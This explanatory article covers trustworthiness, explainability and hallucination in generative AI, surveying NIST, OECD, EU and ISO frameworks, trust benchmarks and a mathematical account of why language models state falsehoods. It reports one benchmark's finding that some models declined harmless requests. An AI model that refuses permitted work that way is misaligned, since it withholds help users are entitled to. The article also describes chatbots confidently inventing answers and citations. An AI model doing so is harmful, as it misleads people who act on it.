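# Trustworthiness and Explainability in Generative AI, and How Hallucination Undermines Them

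## What trust, explainability and hallucination mean here

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or other content by imitating patterns in its training data. The best-known kind is the large language model, which writes text and runs chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and DeepSeek's assistant. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies say that such systems should be trustworthy and explainable. But these systems also produce false statements in the same confident prose as true ones, a fault researchers call hallucination. How much hallucination damages trust and explanation depends on what one means by these terms, all of which people use loosely.

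*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports how three chatbots answered on 11 November 2025 when researchers asked what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong. A diagram in the paper shows one of them beside "Production Guild of Great Britain" and "I don't know".

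The style of the replies gives no sign of the error. The grammar is perfect, and the detail about the stock exchange makes Claude's answer sound better informed than it is. The initials of that answer do not spell PGGB, but the sentence still reads smoothly. Someone who asked only one of the three systems would not see that their answers disagree. A single system can also give several answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of its research for general readers, describes a widely used chatbot that produced three different titles for Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, none of them correct.

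The models in the PGGB test are now a year old. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have dropped substantially since the early models, but they found that the best models available when they wrote still hallucinated.

Fluency and truth can come apart because of the way developers build these models. The first stage is pretraining. The model processes a very large body of text and learns to predict each next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. In effect it learns a probability for any passage, by multiplying the probability of each word given the words before it:

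p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

The model writes by picking a likely next token, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Learning to do this also teaches it many facts, since it can't reliably complete "The capital of France is" without having learned the right city. But the training objective measures only how well the model predicts text, not whether its statements are true.

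*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a pretrained model as a completion machine. It continues text, which is different from doing what a user asks. Developers use post-training to make the model do what users ask. They first train it further on examples of instructions with good responses. Then they have people compare pairs of responses, train a second model to predict which response people prefer, and adjust the language model so that its output scores well with the second model. Several post-training techniques also reduce hallucination, although Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models still rewards guessing over admitting ignorance.

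### Hallucination, factuality and grounding

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers the word "confabulation". The generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines this as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users, and includes output that departs from the user's input or contradicts what the model wrote earlier. NIST notes the objection that "hallucination", the more popular term, attributes human characteristics to software. In psychology, a hallucination is the perception of something that is not there, which at best loosely resembles what a language model does.

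Hallucination covers two kinds of mistake that call for different checks. A factuality error conflicts with real-world facts. In an example from a survey by Huang and colleagues, a model asked about Thomas Edison's contributions to science and technology credits him with the first practical telephone, which was Alexander Graham Bell's. A grounding error conflicts with, or lacks support in, the documents that a user or search tool has supplied. In another example from the survey, a model summarises a passage that places the Nile's origin in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the summary puts it in "the mountain ranges of central Africa". A reader can catch the Nile mistake by checking the summary against the passage, but catching the Edison mistake requires knowing about Edison or looking him up.

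An answer can contain one error without the other. If the supplied document credits Edison with inventing the telephone, a summary that repeats the claim is grounded but false, while one that silently changes Edison to Bell is true but, strictly, ungrounded. The distinction matters because many products now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches for relevant documents and then writes an answer from them. Retrieval helps reduce factuality errors by giving the model better material, but the model can still misreport what it has retrieved. For example, NIST warns that a confabulated summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment.

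Some hallucinations contradict no known fact because they concern things that never existed. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a model writes that an animal called the "Parisian tiger" died out because Paris built the Eiffel Tower. A checker would find no source that contradicts this, only a lack of evidence that the animal ever lived. The definition of hallucination therefore includes unsupported statements as well as false ones.

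Researchers do not all draw the lines in the same place. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) dates from a time when most systems had a fixed source text to translate or summarise, and it treats hallucination simply as the opposite of faithfulness to that source. Once people began asking chatbots open questions with no source attached, this was too narrow, and later surveys, including Huang and colleagues and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), count "factuality" and "faithfulness" hallucinations under one heading. (What they call a faithfulness hallucination includes the grounding error described above. The word "faithful" has another use in connection with explanations, so "grounding" is the safer term.)

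Other papers separate hallucination from factuality. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, judges some of a model's answers against its training data, so a model that repeats a falsehood common in that data has made a factual mistake without hallucinating. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction, arguing that judging factuality requires an outside authority, whereas hallucination depends on whether the response matches the evidence the model was supposed to use. The distinction has some merit, particularly for engineers who want to know which part of a system failed. It is less helpful to a user about to act on the answer, since a falsehood does the same harm whatever its source. A published "hallucination rate" means little unless the reader knows which errors the testers counted. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations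 in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the number of overlapping classification schemes as a sign that the field is still settling its categories.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Engineers had to think about misplaced trust in machines well before chatbots existed. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work on AI still builds on, describes how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. The review also describes the opposite failure in paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

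Lee and See define trust as an attitude of expecting someone or something to help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. They allow that people can trust machines, which some philosophers dispute. Reliance is a behaviour, so a person relies on a chatbot's answer by acting on it, whatever they think of the chatbot. Trust and reliance usually go together, but Lee and See stress that trust guides reliance without determining it. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on. A student with an hour left before a deadline may paste in an answer she half suspects is wrong.

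Trustworthiness differs from both because it belongs to the system, or to the people who run it, rather than to the user. It consists of the properties that justify depending on the system. A user can therefore trust a system more or less than it deserves. Lee and See equate trustworthiness with the automation's capability, while official frameworks define it much more broadly.

Trust should match what a system can do, and Lee and See call such trust calibrated. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, apply these categories to language models and rename distrust "undertrust" to emphasize the drawbacks of being too cautious.

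Calibration in this sense requires more than trust that is right on average. Lee and See add that trust should have resolution, so that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and specificity, so that it attaches to particular functions and moments instead of the whole system. This is hard with language models because their accuracy can vary widely between questions. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, but the same kind of model fails on PGGB. Someone who places moderate trust in every answer could judge the model's overall accuracy correctly and still trust nearly every individual answer too much or too little.

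Trust can also vary with the stakes. One person surveyed by Ryser and colleagues wrote: "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". When the answer had to be correct, the figure dropped to 70 or 80 per cent. This is sensible, but a model is no more reliable on a question just because the question is trivial. The stakes should instead change reliance, that is, how sure one needs to be before acting.

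Overreliance means accepting a wrong output. It is easier to measure than overtrust because an experimenter can plant a wrong answer and see who accepts it. But a single instance of overreliance does not prove overtrust. If a system is right 95 times in 100, even a person who trusts it the right amount will accept some of the five wrong answers unless something distinguishes them from the correct ones.

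The model's own confidence might mark them out. A model has good calibration when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". All three chatbots failed to do this with PGGB.

### Justification, faithful explanation and disclosure

"Explainable" is the most slippery word of the group, because at least three different things go by the name of explanation.

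*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people use chatbots, includes the question of whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo. A chatbot might answer yes and list the years for each city. The list is a justification, because it gives reasons to believe the answer that a reader can check. Kim and colleagues use "explanation" in this everyday sense, and they note that such an explanation supports the answer but may not describe how the model produced it. The model may have reached "yes" without counting years, then produced the list because people like answers with supporting detail. Kim and colleagues think this preference, fed back through training, is probably why language models explain themselves without being asked.

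A faithful explanation correctly describes how the model arrived at its output. Researchers in explainable AI have traditionally sought something closer to this than to a justification, but it is much harder to obtain because it concerns computation inside the model that the user cannot see. An excellent justification may have nothing to do with how the model produced the answer. If the model produced a phrase only because it tends to follow another in the training data, a faithful explanation would reveal no good reason for the answer.

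A justification can be useful even if it doesn't faithfully record what happened inside the model. In another of Huang and colleagues' examples, a model solving 2x + 3 = 11 correctly reaches 2x = 8, then divides by 2 and gets x = 3. Anyone who reads the steps can find the mistake. But the model also generates the justification, and can hallucinate it too. NIST warns of confabulated logic and citations that appear to support an answer and lead people to trust it when they should not.

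The remaining sense is disclosure, or transparency, which covers facts about the system as a whole: what data went into it, how it performed in tests, what its limits are, and that it is an AI. A company can disclose a great deal about a system without explaining any of its individual answers. NIST observes that most developers do not disclose the specific sources of their training data.

### What trust in an answer might track

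Lee and See sorted the grounds for trusting automation into performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Language models have added other possible grounds, specific to the individual answer, and there are now five competing proposals for what trust should depend on. One is the system's measured error rate on tasks of the same kind. Another is the model's confidence in the particular answer. A third is attribution, the link between a statement and a source that supports it, which lets the reader check the statement. Many researchers in explainable AI think trust should depend on a faithful explanation of how the model produced the answer. Some hold that we should instead place trust in the people and institutions behind the system, who can answer for what it does.

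## What the main frameworks require of a trustworthy system

Lee and See equated a machine's trustworthiness with its capability. The official frameworks for AI add privacy, fairness, security, human oversight and accountability for mistakes, so a system that never made an error could still fail them. They also differ in where they place accuracy, which matters here because hallucination most obviously violates that requirement.

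### The general frameworks

An expert group appointed by the European Commission presented the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines derive seven requirements from the conditions that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. People should keep control of the system, and someone should be accountable for its results. The system should also be technically robust and safe, protect privacy and handle data properly, be transparent, treat people fairly, and benefit society and the environment. Accuracy comes under technical robustness and safety, along with reliability, reproducibility and a fallback plan for when something goes wrong. The group gave all seven requirements equal importance. In 2020, after a trial with outside organisations, it turned them into a checklist for developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) to assess themselves.

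The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI a month after the European guidelines. This standard, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), has five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; respect for law, human rights and democracy, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The OECD calls the principles complementary and says they should be considered as a whole.

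The OECD has revised the text twice with generative AI in mind. In 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system to clearly cover systems that produce "content". In 2024 it added passages on misinformation, on uses outside a system's intended purpose, on the information that developers and deployers should disclose, and on people's ability to override, repair or retire a system that behaves badly. The misinformation passage falls under the human rights principle and concerns falsehoods "amplified by AI", which implies that the false claims already exist. A chatbot that makes up the meaning of PGGB creates a new false claim, so its error fits better under robustness, which requires systems to "function appropriately" in normal use.

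ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022), a vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way" instead of listing principles. Its notes give examples of relevant characteristics, including accuracy and transparency, but which ones apply depends on the context. The same chatbot can therefore be trustworthy for someone who wants story ideas and untrustworthy for someone who wants facts. If the definition required only meeting expectations, a company could satisfy it by persuading its customers to expect little. Because it also requires verifiability, a system that is usually right fails if nobody can establish that it is.

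NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations in any sector, takes several definitions from that vocabulary. Its chapter on trustworthiness, which NIST also publishes on its own as *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), names seven characteristics. A trustworthy system is:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- fair, with harmful bias managed
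- privacy-enhanced
- secure and resilient
- explainable and interpretable
- accountable and transparent

Unlike the European expert group, NIST shows how the characteristics on its list relate to one another. It calls "valid and reliable" a necessary condition of trustworthiness and draws it as the base of a diagram, with the others resting on it. NIST draws "accountable and transparent" as a tall box at the side because it relates to all the other characteristics.

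NIST offers little argument for making validity the base, but its definitions suggest one. Validation means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A system that lacks both does not do its job, even if it protects its users' data and its documentation is public. NIST lists "inaccurate but secure, privacy-enhanced, and transparent systems" as undesirable, but it also lists accurate systems that nobody can interpret, so validity is necessary but not sufficient.

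These definitions fit some generative systems better than others. A tool that transcribes medical dictation has an intended use, and a hospital can test it on recordings like those its doctors make. A general chatbot has no single intended use, so testers have no single set of requirements to validate it against. NIST also advises testers to pair every accuracy figure with a realistic test set that represents the expected conditions, and suggests breaking results down by segments of the data. For a chatbot, this would at least show accuracy on questions about capital cities separately from accuracy on questions about obscure initials.

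NIST is now revising the framework. It notes that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The plan does not call for removing references to accuracy or validity.

### What, how and why

The frameworks all call for some kind of explanation, but they divide the subject differently. The European expert group puts the whole subject under transparency, which means that data and processes are traceable, explanations suit the person receiving them, and people are told that they are dealing with an AI and what its capabilities and limits are.

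NIST distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability. Transparency concerns "what happened" in the system, and reflects how much information about the system and its outputs is available to its users. Explainability concerns "how" the system reached a decision, and involves representing its underlying mechanisms. Interpretability concerns "why" it reached that decision, and what the output means given the system's purpose. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application. The bank is being transparent if it tells the applicant that a model made the decision and what data it used. An engineer could explain the decision by describing how the model combined those data. The applicant could interpret the decision after learning that the model treats a short credit history as a sign of risk.

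NIST's transparency is close to what the previous section called disclosure, and its explainability is close to faithful explanation. Justification has no obvious place in the framework. If a chatbot lists dates to support an answer, a developer could easily count the list as interpretability because it looks like a "why", and the framework's wording does little to prevent this.

The OECD combines these ideas and qualifies them. It says people should receive plain information on the "factors, processes and/or logic" that led to an output, so that those affected can understand the output, but only "where feasible and useful". Read strictly, this requires a faithful explanation of each piece of generated content. The qualification exempts any developer who can't provide one, which is a considerable exemption in the case of large language models. The OECD doesn't apply this condition to its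 next item, which is information that lets people harmed by an output challenge it.

According to NIST, a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, private, secure or fair, but it is difficult to tell whether an opaque one has these qualities. NIST also writes that transparency "increases confidence in the AI system", but useful disclosures can also reduce confidence. If a company discloses that its model invents one citation in ten, for example, its users should trust the model less.

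### Confabulation in NIST's generative AI profile

The general frameworks were written before most people had used a chatbot. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which applies its 2023 framework to twelve risks that the technology creates or worsens. These include confabulation, NIST's word for hallucination, as well as information about weapons and dangerous or hateful content.

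NIST treats confabulation as a natural result of predicting the next word, and considers it a particular problem when a prompt is open-ended and calls for a long answer, or when a good answer needs expert or highly contextual knowledge. In footnotes, NIST describes legal confabulations as pervasive in the leading models of the time and notes that people may want image, audio and video generators to invent things. It also says the scale of downstream harm is difficult to estimate.

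NIST lists the trustworthiness characteristics that each risk affects. For confabulation these are valid and reliable, safe, fair, and explainable and interpretable. Accountable and transparent is not on the list, although NIST does attach it to the neighbouring risk of "human-AI configuration", which covers people relying too much on a system. This split has some logic, since a company can be open about its model's errors while the model goes on making them. But it also treats the false statement and a person's belief in it as separate risks, even though NIST observes that excessive deference to machines makes confabulation more dangerous.

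The profile then suggests more than two hundred actions, each tagged with the risks it addresses. Under those tagged with confabulation, an organisation should set minimum performance thresholds before release and use them to decide whether to deploy the system. It should test claims about the model's abilities with empirically validated methods, and avoid generalising from narrow or anecdotal tests. (Elsewhere NIST gives the example that passing a professional licensing exam does not show that a model is valid or reliable in that profession.) Testers should also check that their metrics measure the intended concept. After release, the organisation should monitor for confabulation, record errors and near misses, and retrain or withdraw models that perform outside the limits it has set.

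One recommended action is for organisations to review and verify the sources and citations in a system's output, both before deployment and during ongoing monitoring. Others use techniques from explainable AI, such as removing or changing words in a prompt to see how this affects the output.

NIST tags its actions on comparing output with known true data and on fact-checking as "information integrity", so a compliance officer who filtered the tables for "confabulation" would miss both. Under "confabulation", NIST does not tell developers to make a model express doubt or decline to answer. It also sets no acceptable rate of false statements, leaving each organisation to choose its own threshold.

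### What the EU AI Act adds

The frameworks discussed so far are voluntary. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties enforceable by fines, but its accuracy rules apply to only some generative AI.

Article 15, the EU AI Act's main rule on accuracy, requires "high-risk" systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the same systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The Act's list includes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, but not the same kind of tool in a private law firm. Article 15 could therefore apply to a tool that summarizes case law when a judge uses it, but not when a lawyer at a private firm does.

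Article 50 of the EU AI Act also imposes disclosure duties that apply whatever the level of risk. Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic content so that machines can detect it. These duties don't cover accuracy, so a chatbot that identifies itself as an AI complies with the first even if it then invents a dissertation title.

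The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on how to comply, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a standard documentation form, most of which is meant for regulators and companies that build on the models. The safety chapter singles out the risks of weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but not everyday hallucination. The Act sets no maximum rate of false statements for any model.

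The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's power to enforce these duties began in August 2026. The Act set the same starting date for the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI and, as adopted, for the rules on most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as courts and recruitment, so readers cannot rely on the date in the 2024 text to tell whether Article 15 already binds a provider. The Commission also proposed extra time for marking synthetic content.

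### Turning the lists into tests

Researchers have to turn the terms "appropriate accuracy" and "fair" into scored questions before they can compare two models. They have built several benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, to do this, and what they chose to include shows which parts of trustworthiness are easy to test.

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in eight areas: toxicity, stereotypes, three forms of robustness, privacy, machine ethics and fairness. GPT-4 generally did better on standard tests but was easier to mislead with hostile instructions, possibly because it followed instructions more precisely. The paper mostly treats a model as trustworthy if it avoids producing harmful, biased or private material, often under attack. Truthfulness is not one of the eight areas. The closest test, part of robustness, uses questions about events after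 the models' training data ended, and some of these questions let the model answer "I don't know".

*TrustLLM* (2024) added truthfulness to the requirements. It sets out principles for eight dimensions of trustworthiness: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. Its benchmark scores 16 models on the first six, using more than 30 datasets. The paper discusses transparency and accountability but does not score them. The truthfulness tests cover hallucination and whether a model corrects a false premise in the user's question or agrees with it.

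*TrustGen* (2025) extends the approach to image generators and models that handle both pictures and text. It produces new test cases instead of using a fixed set, which makes it harder for a model to do well just because the test questions were in its training data. For language models, it scores truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics and risks from more advanced AI. It also has no score for transparency or accountability.

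Both omissions have a practical cause. These benchmarks grade a model's replies to prompts, and no reply can establish whether the company documents its training data or compensates people its product harms. If asked, the model could hallucinate an answer. Assessing accountability requires examining the organisation, which takes longer than running a script and is hard to reduce to a number.

*A Study on the Framework for Evaluating the Ethics and Trustworthiness* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that includes the items that the benchmarks omit. The researchers, who work at Samsung SDS, drew on published research and on the AI policies of South Korea, the United States, the EU and China. The framework's elements include fairness, transparency, accountability, safety, privacy, accuracy, consistency, robustness, explainability, copyright protection and the traceability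 of sources. Hallucination comes under accuracy. For accountability, the assessor must establish who is responsible when a system malfunctions and whether there are mechanisms to deal with the malfunction. The assessment methods include human expert review, user experience studies and automated benchmarks.

Jeong and colleagues argue that existing evaluation focuses too much on performance and accuracy to deal with the social problems of generative AI. This is a fair criticism of conventional machine-learning metrics, but it applies less to *DecodingTrust*, which measures many of those problems and has no heading for factual accuracy. Their own definitions of transparency and explainability overlap. Transparency is whether people can understand and explain how a model works and how it arrived at its results, while explainability is whether the system can explain specific results in a form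 that humans understand. NIST would put most of both under "explainable and interpretable", so a buyer may learn little about a system's transparency under one scheme from a high transparency score under another.

### A legal summary with one invented case

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot to summarise the case law on a point of contract. The summary is well written and cites six decisions. Five are real and accurately described. The sixth has a plausible name, a court, a year and a holding that supports the client's position, but it does not exist. The table applies NIST's seven characteristics to this summary.

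| Characteristic | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Fails | A summary of case law is for stating what courts have decided, and no court decided the sixth case. |
| Safe | Depends on the use | NIST's definition covers danger to life, health, property or the environment. The client may lose money if nobody checks. |
| Secure and resilient | Passes | The error needed no attack or unusual event. |
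| Accountable and transparent | Depends on the provider and the firm | Both may have documented the risk and named someone to deal with errors, and the case would still be false. |
| Explainable and interpretable | Fails | The invented case looks like a reason for the conclusion, and nothing in the summary tells the lawyer how the model produced it. |
| Privacy-enhanced | Probably passes | An invented case could still attach a false story to a real person's name. |
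| Fair | Unknown | One summary can't show whether the model makes more errors for some groups or languages. |

Only two characteristics clearly fail, but NIST treats validity as a necessary condition of trustworthiness, so good results for security and privacy can't compensate for the missing case. NIST adds that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. Counting passes and failures could therefore make the system seem more trustworthy than it is.

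A single invented case is not enough to show that the chatbot fails on validity, because NIST's characteristics apply to systems rather than individual outputs. A law firm might reasonably call the chatbot reliable, and check the citations anyway, if it invents a case once in ten thousand summaries, but should probably not use it for this work if it does so in every third summary. The table identifies which characteristic is at stake, but only repeated testing on legal questions can show how badly the system does.

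The summary's lack of explainability doesn't help the lawyer tell which of the six citations is false, because the summary doesn't explain how the model produced the five real ones either. Searching for each case in a legal database would identify the false one. NIST recommends this sort of check in its action on sources and citations, but it doesn't list traceable sources as a separate characteristic. Jeong and colleagues do list source traceability separately, which comes closer to what the lawyer needs.

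### When the requirements conflict

Critics object that such lists name every desirable property without ranking them, so they don't help when two properties conflict. NIST concedes much of this, noting possible conflicts between accuracy and interpretability, between interpretability and privacy, and between privacy and accuracy when data are scarce. NIST writes that analysis can reveal these trade-offs, but that how to resolve them depends on the values relevant to the context.

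Generative AI adds conflicts of its own. A chatbot connected to a law firm's past files can cite the documents behind each statement, which helps with accuracy, but the citations may reveal one client's affairs to a lawyer who works for another. Full disclosure of training data would help outsiders investigate errors, but it can conflict with privacy and commercial secrecy. NIST tells organisations to balance transparency about data against the proprietary nature of their training methods. Refusing to answer avoids hallucination but can make a model less useful, and *TrustLLM* found some models so cautious that they declined harmless requests.

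The frameworks do set some priorities, so the objection is too strong if it means they set none. NIST treats one characteristic as the base for the others. Its *AI RMF 1.0* also directs organisations to stop development and deployment safely where the risks are unacceptable, until they can manage them. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) reports that the European expert group's final guidelines went further than the draft in dealing with tension between ethical requirements. According to a set of reading notes, *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the group accepted that principles can conflict, as when predictive policing sets prevention of harm against autonomy. But it held that some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be balanced against other goods. These limits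 rule out the worst options, but the law firm must still decide how much confidentiality to give up for better citations.

Defenders reply that no general list could do that, and that the frameworks are supposed to be adapted to each use. An error rate that is harmless in a tool for naming pets would be intolerable in one for prescribing drugs. NIST describes its framework as "use-case agnostic" for this reason, and its recent work goes further in the same direction. As ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports, in August 2026 NIST published a draft four-stage method, the TEVV-Athlon Framework, with which organisations can build their own evaluations in place of one-size-fits-all tests. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.)

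This reply is convincing for an organisation that has a specific task and the staff to work on it. The law firm could put accuracy about legal authorities first, require the system to find every cited case in a database before it shows a summary, and limit each lawyer's searches to files they are already allowed to see. This would remove most of the conflict between citation and confidentiality.

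Adapting the list works less well for general chatbots. The provider can't adapt it to uses it doesn't know about, and a person using a chatbot at home has no risk management process. Adaptation also lets an organisation set its own threshold, and a seller may choose one that its product already meets. The ISO/IEC definition partly addresses this by requiring verification, provided that someone other than the seller can carry it out. Even then, verification describes how a system performs over many uses, so the lawyer with six citations still has to find out which one is false.

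## Why language models state falsehoods, and whether this can be stopped

A language model trained on thousands of judgments learns what a legal citation looks like. It can use that pattern to write a convincing citation, but the pattern doesn't show whether the case exists. Kalai and colleagues based a mathematical account of hallucination on this difference between patterns and particular facts. They released it as a preprint in September 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. In their account, pretraining produces errors even if the training text contains none, and the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing.

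False training text causes hallucinations too, since models repeat errors they have read. In their OpenAI preprint, Kalai and colleagues assume error-free text to show that cleaning up the data would not be enough. This needs proof because a few trivial models never err, such as one that always writes "I don't know" and one that recites documents from an error-free training set. Neither model learns how likely any text is, including text outside the training set, which is the purpose of pretraining.

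### Recognising valid text and writing it

Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a simpler task, which they call "Is it valid?" (IIV), where a classifier labels a text as valid or as an error. Half of the texts come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and half are errors picked at random. For example, "There are 2 Ds in LADDER" is valid, and "There is 1 G in CAT" is an error.

Any language model can serve as such a classifier, because it already assigns a probability to every text. One sets a cut-off and labels a text valid if the model gives it a higher probability than that. Theorem 1 links the mistakes in this test to the falsehoods the model writes:

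err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text written by the model is an error.
- errᵢᵢᵥ is the model's rate of wrong labels in the IIV test.
- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of errors, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each. Together they make up all plausible texts, leaving out gibberish. The cut-off is 1/|E|.
- δ is |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above the cut-off. The model writes a text from T with probability p̂(T), and a text drawn from the training distribution belongs to T with probability p(T).

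The proof covers the two ways a model can fail the test. First, the model may label a false text valid because it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|. It then writes the text with that probability, although the text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate in writing as to its error rate on the test. Second, the model may label some valid texts errors because it gives them too little probability. If δ is small, the model still gives the low-probability texts as a group about the right total probability. The valid texts in the group can take up at most |V|/|E| of that total, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and the rest goes to errors.

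So if δ and |V|/|E| are small, a model that wrote only valid text could also tell valid text from errors almost perfectly. In this sense, writing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it, so whatever makes recognition difficult also produces errors in writing. Researchers have studied the causes of misclassification for decades.

Spelling follows consistent patterns, so a good model learns to recognise correct spelling and rarely misspells. Counting letters also follows a rule, but a model can be badly suited to it. When OpenAI's researchers and their co-author asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model processes the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. A better model can eliminate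 errors of this kind.

Birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI compares the problem to labelling photographs of pets with the animals' birthdays. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no algorithm can work out a birthday from a photograph. If a model has never seen a person's birthday, its labels for statements about that birthday are no more accurate than coin tosses. On such facts errᵢᵢᵥ is close to ½, so by the theorem err is close to 1.

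### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many such facts a model will encounter. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the method estimates a 20 in 100 chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species not yet caught.

The singleton rate applies this to training data. It is the number of questions answered exactly once in the data, divided by the number of training examples, leaving out examples whose answer is "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. A model could memorise the facts that appear once, but their number indicates how many other birthdays are missing from the data.

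The full statement, Theorem 3 in the *Nature* paper, has some correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has. For birthdays m is 364. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the bound comes to about 18%. With only a few thousand examples the third term exceeds 1 and the bound is useless, so this is a result about large datasets.

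The theorem assumes that each fact is arbitrary, so nothing else in the data helps predict it, and that there is one way to write each answer. It also assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as those in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this last assumption unrealistic, but they expect more errors where it fails. In their supplementary proofs, they describe an algorithm whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate, so a much stronger general bound is impossible under these assumptions. They also report that an empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

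This explains why a model can be reliable about capital cities but not about obscure people. Most capitals appear many times in the training data, so the singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem predicts no errors. An ordinary person's date of death may appear only once, in an obituary. Someone deciding how far to trust an answer could therefore ask how often people have written the fact down.

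But this rule of thumb fails for references to books and articles. Authors publicise their work, so most titles appear in several places, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. A low singleton rate removes only one cause of error, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be another, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

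### How calibration forces the errors

The remaining term, δ, measures the calibration of the probabilities with which a model writes texts, which is different from the match between its stated confidence and its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a weather forecaster. A very weak requirement is that the forecaster's average predicted chance of rain should match the share of days on which it rains. One could also require the two to match on the days when the forecast was above some threshold. δ checks for this second kind of match at the single threshold 1/|E|.

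Pretraining tends to make δ small. It minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts x, which is large when the model gives little probability to texts that do occur. If the model gave the texts in T too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by some factor and rescaling the rest would lower the cross-entropy. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the size of the cross-entropy's slope with respect to this factor, measured where the factor is 1. At a minimum the slope is zero, so a model flexible enough to make such adjustments should end up with a small δ.

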